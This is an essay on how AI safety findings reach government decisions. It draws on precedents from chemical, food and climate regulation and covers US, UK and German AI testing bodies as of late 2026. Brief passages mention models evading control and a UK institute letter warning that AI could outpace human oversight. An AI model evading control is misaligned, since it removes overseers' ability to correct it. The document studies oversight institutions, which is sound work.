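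Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes by the end of November. The new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal law, require more incident reports, and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. The changes address criticism of the July bill, but they may drive away Republicans whose support the bill needs.

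Other members would give the power to different parts of the government. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents, and Senator Mark Warner would have NIST lead testing, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator, proposes an independent safety agency. If Congress passed several of these bills without reconciling them, a company might answer to Commerce, Homeland Security and NIST for the same model.

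Responsibility for AI is also split among committees in Congress. Some Democrats want a single AI committee, but several incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees. An AI agency founded without an agreement on oversight could end up answering to dozens of committees, as the Department of Homeland Security did.

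## How scientific findings reach decisions

Several of the American proposals would send a dangerous finding to someone with the power to act on it, but that person may still get it too late, misunderstand it or ignore it because it is unwelcome. For decades, governments have had the same trouble with findings about chemicals, food and the climate. Most of their remedies concern the link between scientists and decision-makers, and a government can use them with any form of AI safety body.

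### Estimating a danger and deciding what to do

Risk assessment is the scientific estimate of how large a danger is, and risk management is the political or legal decision about what to do about it. American regulators began to separate the two in the 1970s. An early EPA framework for judging cancer risks from pesticides recommended analysing the health data independently of the economic impact, according to the EPA's history of its work on risk.

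The courts then gave risk assessment legal weight. The American workplace safety regulator had tried to cut carcinogens as far as technology allowed. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down its limit on benzene because the regulator had not considered whether the actual concentrations posed a significant health risk. *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* describes the ruling as a major push for risk assessment in government.

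Critics were attacking decisions on saccharin, formaldehyde and asbestos. An industry group and a bill in the House of Representatives proposed moving risk assessment from the regulators to a separate body. Congress asked for a study, and a National Research Council committee of 14 scientists, lawyers and other specialists wrote *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), often called the Red Book.

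The committee wanted a clear conceptual distinction between scientific assessment and policymaking. It warned that if political or economic considerations seem to influence the science, people stop trusting the assessment and the decision may lose legitimacy. But it opposed a separate body. It had surveyed how agencies were organised and found no clear evidence that more administrative separation meant less political influence on assessments. In the chapter *Recommendations*, it also described practical problems with separation. Assessors need to know which options policymakers are considering, because each option leads to a different level of exposure. Policymakers need to hear directly from assessors how uncertain the result is.

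The committee proposed rules in place of reorganisation:

- Before a significant decision, the agency publishes a written assessment that separates scientific findings from policy judgements. This includes important decisions not to regulate.
- Independent scientists review the assessment before the agency announces what it plans to do, because agencies are less open to criticism afterwards.
- The reviewers cannot overrule the agency, but it should discuss their important criticisms in public.
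- In an emergency the agency acts first and sends its assessment for review promptly afterwards.

This advice suits AI bodies well, particularly the exception for emergencies. The committee thought the basic problem was sparse and uncertain knowledge of the hazards, which no reorganisation would cure. That diagnosis may be even more relevant to AI bodies, because methods for testing frontier models are immature too, and moving the testers to another department does not improve them.

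The two jobs are hard to separate. Suppose testers ask a model 100 times for help with a nerve agent and it never gives any. The measured success rate is 0%, but a model that helped 3% of the time would still produce that result in about one in 20 such tests. A 3% rate would mean 300 successes if 10,000 people tried. Whether the testers report "none" or "up to 3%" depends partly on how cautious the government wants to be, which is not a scientific question. The committee proposed setting defaults for such choices in advance. Experts would recommend them, accountable officials would adopt them after public comment, and scientists could depart from them if they gave scientific reasons.

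William Ruckelshaus, who returned to run the EPA in 1983, said that risk assessment "must be based on scientific evidence and scientific consensus only", according to Regulation's *The Peril of Risk Assessment* (1991). The committee had already concluded that this was impossible and tried instead to make the policy choices visible, which seems more realistic.

### What the critics changed

Later critics thought the 1983 model involved the public and decision-makers too late. After a series of controversies over particular chemicals, the National Research Council published *Understanding Risk* in 1996. Its main recommendation, according to *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*, was that the decision to be made, and not only the available science, should determine what an assessment covers. Assessors would also consider harms that matter to the people affected,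 such as economic losses and damage to social or cultural values.

The council revised its model in 2009 in *Science and Decisions*. By then, communities near polluting sites were complaining that assessments examined one chemical at a time, although residents were exposed to many through their air and water. According to *The Role of Cumulative Risk Assessment in Decisions about Environmental Justice*, the council warned that assessments that ignored combined risks might become irrelevant to many decisions. It also recommended that officials and scientists agree on the options before an assessment begins, so decision-makers help choose the question but do not take part in answering it.

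Japan's experience after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident shows why this early conversation matters. Its Food Safety Commission assessed radioactive material in food and concluded that an extra cumulative dose above about 100 millisieverts could increase health risks, but that it could not assess smaller doses. A critic complained in a public comment that the report was just a store of data and gave no estimate of how much the risk rose even above that level. *Discussion on the boundary of risk assessment and risk management* suggests that the underlying problem was who should be responsible for what. The health ministry still had to set limits for everyday food, where doses were far below 100 millisieverts.

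A test showing that a model can complete 60% of a set of hacking exercises may be excellent science, but it does not give a bank supervisor enough information to decide whether to order emergency repairs. The supervisor would also need to know which systems are vulnerable, how skilled an attacker must be and how soon a similar model will be freely available.

### Boundary organisations and useful advice

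In a 2001 article, the American political scientist David Guston gave the name "boundary organisations" to bodies that continuously manage the relationship between science and politics and answer to both. They produce things that both sides can use, such as a shared model or an agreed report. Scientists and policymakers both take part in the work, with help from professional mediators.

The Health Effects Institute in Boston studies air pollution. The EPA and the motor industry each provide about half of its core funding, so neither can easily claim that it works for the other. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment instead had a governing board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and its reports usually offered options rather than recommendations. Being fair to both parties protected the content of its about 750 published studies, but Congress still stopped funding it in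 1995.

David Cash and seven colleagues, including Guston, published the best-known account of when such advice works in 2003. They drew on case studies of sustainable development, including water management and climate forecasting, and concluded that people use scientific advice when they see it as having three qualities:

- Salience. The advice is relevant to a decision that the recipient has to make, and arrives in time.
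- Credibility. The evidence and arguments meet scientific standards.
- Legitimacy. The process was fair to people with different values and interests.

Cash and colleagues also found that efforts to improve one quality often damage another. Scientists who work closely with a minister learn what the minister needs, but outsiders may start to doubt their conclusions. A large panel with members from every interest group may seem fair but take so long that the advice arrives after the decision. Their evidence comes from case studies, so it is better at showing how advice fails than at measuring how much each quality matters. Their work still explains a common mistake in designing AI bodies, which is to hire excellent scientists and assume their findings will be used.

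### Scientists inside the regulator: the EPA's research office

The EPA kept its scientists inside the agency but separate from the officials who wrote the rules, which was close to what the 1983 committee had recommended. The Office of Research and Development had laboratories around the country and about 1,500 staff. One of its programmes, the Integrated Risk Information System, estimated how dangerous particular chemicals were and at what dose. The air, water and waste offices combined those estimates with data on people's exposure to set limits.

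The arrangement produced respected science, but often slowly. The agency began updating its assessment of inhaled formaldehyde in the late 1990s and released a draft in 2010. A National Academies panel criticised the draft's methods and clarity the next year. The agency's leaders suspended the work in 2019, their successors restarted it in 2021, and the agency published the final version in August 2024. Careful review explains part of the delay, but the suspension was a political choice.

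On 18 July 2025 the EPA announced that it would close the office. It moved some of the scientists to the offices that write rules and set up a smaller science office under the administrator. The agency's leaders argued that this would put science at the forefront of its rule-making. The chemicals office was to get more than 130 additional staff to deal with a backlog of reviews. Scientists who sit beside the rule-writers may produce more timely answers, but they also report to managers with deadlines, and nobody has the separate job of studying a danger that no current rule covers.

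The research office was independent of the air and water offices, which wrote the rules, but never of the agency's administrator, who could abolish it without a new act of Congress. A government that puts AI testers in a separate division of an agency should expect the same weakness unless the law protects the division.

### One body assesses and others decide: European food safety

The European Union separates the assessment of food risks from decisions about what to allow. In 1996 the British government admitted a probable link between mad cow disease and a fatal human brain disease, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. The EU responded to that crisis and others with a general food law in 2002, which created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). EFSA assesses risks and publishes its opinions, and the Commission and the member states make the decisions.

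EU law requires the European Commission to take the opinion of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) into account, though the Commission may also consider other legitimate factors, such as public preferences. For genetically modified food, the Commission must explain any draft decision that departs from the opinion. EFSA can examine a danger without being asked, and must publish minority views from its panels. If another scientific body disagrees with EFSA on a point of substance, the two must try to resolve the difference or explain it publicly.

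The EU's food safety system can act on a scientific finding within months. In May 2021 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that titanium dioxide, a white colouring in sweets and sauces, could no longer be considered safe as a food additive, because it could not rule out damage to DNA. The Commission banned it from food in January 2022 and gave companies six months to adapt. AI developers plan model releases in weeks, so even eight months would be far too slow for most AI findings.

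In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, but the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded later that year that it was unlikely to cause cancer in people. Opponents distrusted EFSA partly because it had relied on industry studies that the public could not read. More than a million people signed a petition on the subject, and in 2019 the EU changed the law so that EFSA publishes the studies companies submit. In 2023 member states failed to agree on renewing glyphosate's approval, and the Commission renewed it for ten years.

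Separating scientific assessment from decision-making made clear who was responsible for each, but it did not settle the dispute over glyphosate. It also left the European Food Safety Authority dependent on company data. AI testers depend on company data too, and publishing it would be harder in their case because it could reveal trade secrets or help attackers.

### Advice that demands an answer: the Climate Change Committee

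The British Climate Change Act of 2008 requires the government to respond to expert advice. It created the Climate Change Committee, a small group of experts with its own staff. The committee recommends limits on emissions for five-year periods and reports to Parliament on progress by the end of June each year. The government must present a reply to Parliament by 15 October. If it sets a different limit from the one the committee recommended, it must publish its reasons.

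This duty takes little work to meet and ensures that ministers respond to the advice. They remain free to reject it, but they have to do so in public and by a known date, which gives journalists and opposition parties a fixed occasion to ask questions. Governments of different parties accepted the committee's main recommendations on the level of each of the first six limits.

The government has done worse at carrying out the policies. In 2024 the committee judged that credible plans covered only about a third of the emissions cuts needed to meet the 2030 target. The government can meet its legal duty by sending a reply that changes little. It also appoints the committee's chair, so it can weaken the committee without amending the act. The committee had no permanent chair for about two years after June 2023.

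### Seven requirements

These precedents, and the research on advice, point to seven things that an AI body needs if its findings are to reach decisions.

- Regular contact between scientists and policy staff. They should agree on the question before the tests begin and discuss the uncertainty afterwards. The scientists should write the conclusions alone.
- A named recipient. For each type of finding, one official should know that the next step is theirs. A cyber-attack capability might go to the head of the cybersecurity agency, and evidence that a model evades control to a specific minister.
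- A duty to respond. The recipient should have to say what they will do and why. The Climate Change Committee's timetable of several months suits a yearly report, but a finding two weeks before a release needs an answer within days.
- Freedom to publish. The body should be able to publish without a minister's approval, after a check for dangerous details. A public summary can accompany a secret version.
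- Protected funding. A budget set for several years makes it harder to punish an unwelcome finding, though the Office of Technology Assessment shows that a legislature can still end it.
- Pay that attracts experts. Advice is not credible if the developers' own scientists can easily dismiss it.
- Security clearance. Both the testers and the recipients need permission to handle secret information.

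Security clearance matters more for AI than it did for food or the climate. When the UK government founded its institute, it argued that only governments could test for national security risks, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. The AI Security Institute has left its work on dual-use science (research with both peaceful and military uses) out of a public account of its research. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge credibility, so some independent scientists should also have clearance to review the secret work.

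Many AI findings also go to a company, not a minister. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the British institute has identified dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests, and usually only the developer can fix them. But as Wählisch points out, a company can mention government testing in its report on a model without disclosing what the testers found, how it responded or whether they thought the response was adequate. The duty to respond should therefore also apply to developers. A law could require a developer to state, before releasing a model, which serious findings it has and has not fixed.

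### The British letter of November 2026

The British institute's most visible attempt to influence a decision was its directors' letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, dated Sunday 29 November. Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the day before. On Monday he read passages from the letter to the Liaison Committee, the group of MPs who chair Parliament's other committees, and the government published it that afternoon.

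In the letter, the directors warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models at an accelerating rate. Their central conclusion was that "on the current course" AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they described themselves as highly uncertain about this. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. A summary by the business magazine Inc. Russia reported that the evidence included figures from Anthropic showing that Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of the company's research tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February.

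Much of the evidence came from the companies' own estimates, a limitation acknowledged in the letter. The same dependence on companies caused trouble for EFSA. The institute has close relations with OpenAI and Anthropic, and without those relations it could not have seen some of the most useful information.

Burnham told the MPs that he would create and chair a cabinet committee on AI. He also set out four principles for an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027: human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting.

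The letter's effect is less clear. A cyber-attack had forced Britain's work and pensions department to take services offline the previous week, and Burnham thought the attackers had used AI. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes a commentator who credited both the attack and the letter with getting the prime minister "truly exercised". Burnham praised Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, for improving his colleagues' understanding over several months. He admitted he "had to be persuaded" to give the post a seat in cabinet, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. The letter probably gave him words and authority for a position he was already moving towards.

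Regular contact had made it easier for the institute's findings to reach the prime minister. The institute's technology chief was also the prime minister's AI adviser until the end of September, and the institute has been part of the same office as the prime minister's staff since July, according to The Stack's *Patrick Vallance put in charge of new UK AI taskforce*.

But the arrangement depends on goodwill. Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, and no law would have required publication or a reply if he had disliked it. The new committee is meant to "unlock the opportunities of AI" as well as manage its risks, and the chair of the pro-growth AI Taskforce reports directly to Burnham, according to *AI to power change at the heart of government*. A harder test would be a finding that a model the government had already bought for its own offices was unsafe.

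On 18 November, two weeks before the letter, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee concluded that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. It also listed ten gaps in the British system, starting with the lack of any definition of acceptable harm and including the lack of a power to restrict or stop a model's release.

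Without a defined threshold, the institute can report that a model's ability to help make weapons has doubled, but no official can say whether that is too much. The scientists must then either report the result without a conclusion or make the political judgement themselves. By convention the government should answer the committee's report within two months, by about mid-January 2027, but it has no deadline for answering the institute's findings.

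### The United States and Germany

The table applies the seven requirements to three testing bodies as they stood in late 2026.

| Requirement | United Kingdom | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular contact | Yes; testers and policy staff work in one institute | Informal, with a White House office | Early; the institute draws on two agencies |
| Named recipient | The prime minister in practice, nobody in law | No public rule | Not settled |
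| Duty to respond | None | None | None |
| Freedom to publish | Wide in practice, unprotected | Reports halted | Not settled |
| Protected funding | Political promises | $10 million a year, which Congress can change | No long-term plan |
| Competitive pay | Up to £145,000 | A cap on the number of technical experts | Federal pay rule applies |
| Security clearance | Works with the security agencies | Other agencies hold much of the secret expertise | Industry wants the institute to have access to secrets |

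None of the three has a duty to respond, although such a duty would take almost no resources. Governments may avoid it because a published reply would commit them to a position on a dangerous model before they have decided what they want. That reason is understandable, but the duty is useful because it would make them take a position.

The American centre stopped publishing its reports and now informally briefs a White House office. This may give its findings a more powerful audience, but probably not a receptive one. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

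Germany has not yet said who must act on a serious finding, but it can still write the rules before the first one. According to Wählisch, it should name the authority that can demand a correction, say when the institute must involve the two German agencies or the EU's AI Office, and set conditions for telling the public. Germany's National Security Council could receive findings about urgent dangers, because the chancellor chairs it. The EU's AI Office is a better recipient when the remedy is to restrict a general-purpose model, since it has that power and the German authorities do not.

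Wählisch also suggests publishing aggregate figures, anonymised case studies and accounts of policy changes when the details must stay secret. A yearly count of serious findings, and of how many led to a fix, would let outsiders see whether anyone was acting on them, without revealing how to attack a model.

### Closeness and distance in each form

The dispute over the American centre showed that a body close to a leader may get a quick hearing but lose credibility, while a more distant one is easier to believe but also easier to ignore. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle tried to reconcile access with credibility by describing the British institute's staff as scientists and not politicians, but he also ruled out some subjects of study. Ministers are entitled to set priorities, but if they choose every question, they can avoid unwelcome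 answers without interfering in any test.

A legal duty to reply publicly to a safety body's findings can make its distance from the leader less of a handicap, and can help more than moving it closer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of a close body's findings reach the leader, but staff weaken half of them on the way, so the leader sees 45% intact. Only 50% of a distant body's findings arrive, but all of those are intact. If the duty to reply raises the distant body's share to 80%, it does much better than either body does without the rule.

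Coordinating secretariats are the closest to decision-makers but do the least scientific work. They can spread a finding quickly, but they have to summarise results they did not produce. Each summary can leave out the uncertainty that the 1983 committee wanted scientists to explain directly to decision-makers. A secretariat should therefore pass on the original finding with its own advice attached, and give the scientists a chance to speak to ministers. It should also publish a record of which ministry accepted responsibility.

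A technical institute can advise ministers closely and still keep some distance from them by using different people or publications for each role. The British institute did this when it supplied the secretariat for an international scientific review of AI safety, which began after the 2023 summit. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the review, which involved experts from 30 countries, the EU and the United Nations, according to the AI Security Institute. The review gave policymakers an account of the science that no single government controlled, while the institute's own staff briefed British ministers. But a broad review takes months, so it suits questions about where the technology is heading better than a decision about one model. For urgent findings, an institute still needs a minister with a duty to reply, which requires a statute even if the institute remains advisory.

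In a full agency, scientists and decision-makers work under one head, so findings reach decisions most directly. But the agency may adjust its science to suit the decision it prefers, exaggerating a risk to justify an order or playing one down because the order would be hard to defend in court. The EPA's research office reduced that danger until the agency's leaders closed it. A law could give an AI agency's scientists their own director with a fixed term, the right to publish, and outside reviewers with security clearance. It could also require the agency to publish the scientists' assessment when it decides not to act, because companies can challenge an order in court but the public may never learn of a decision to let a model through.
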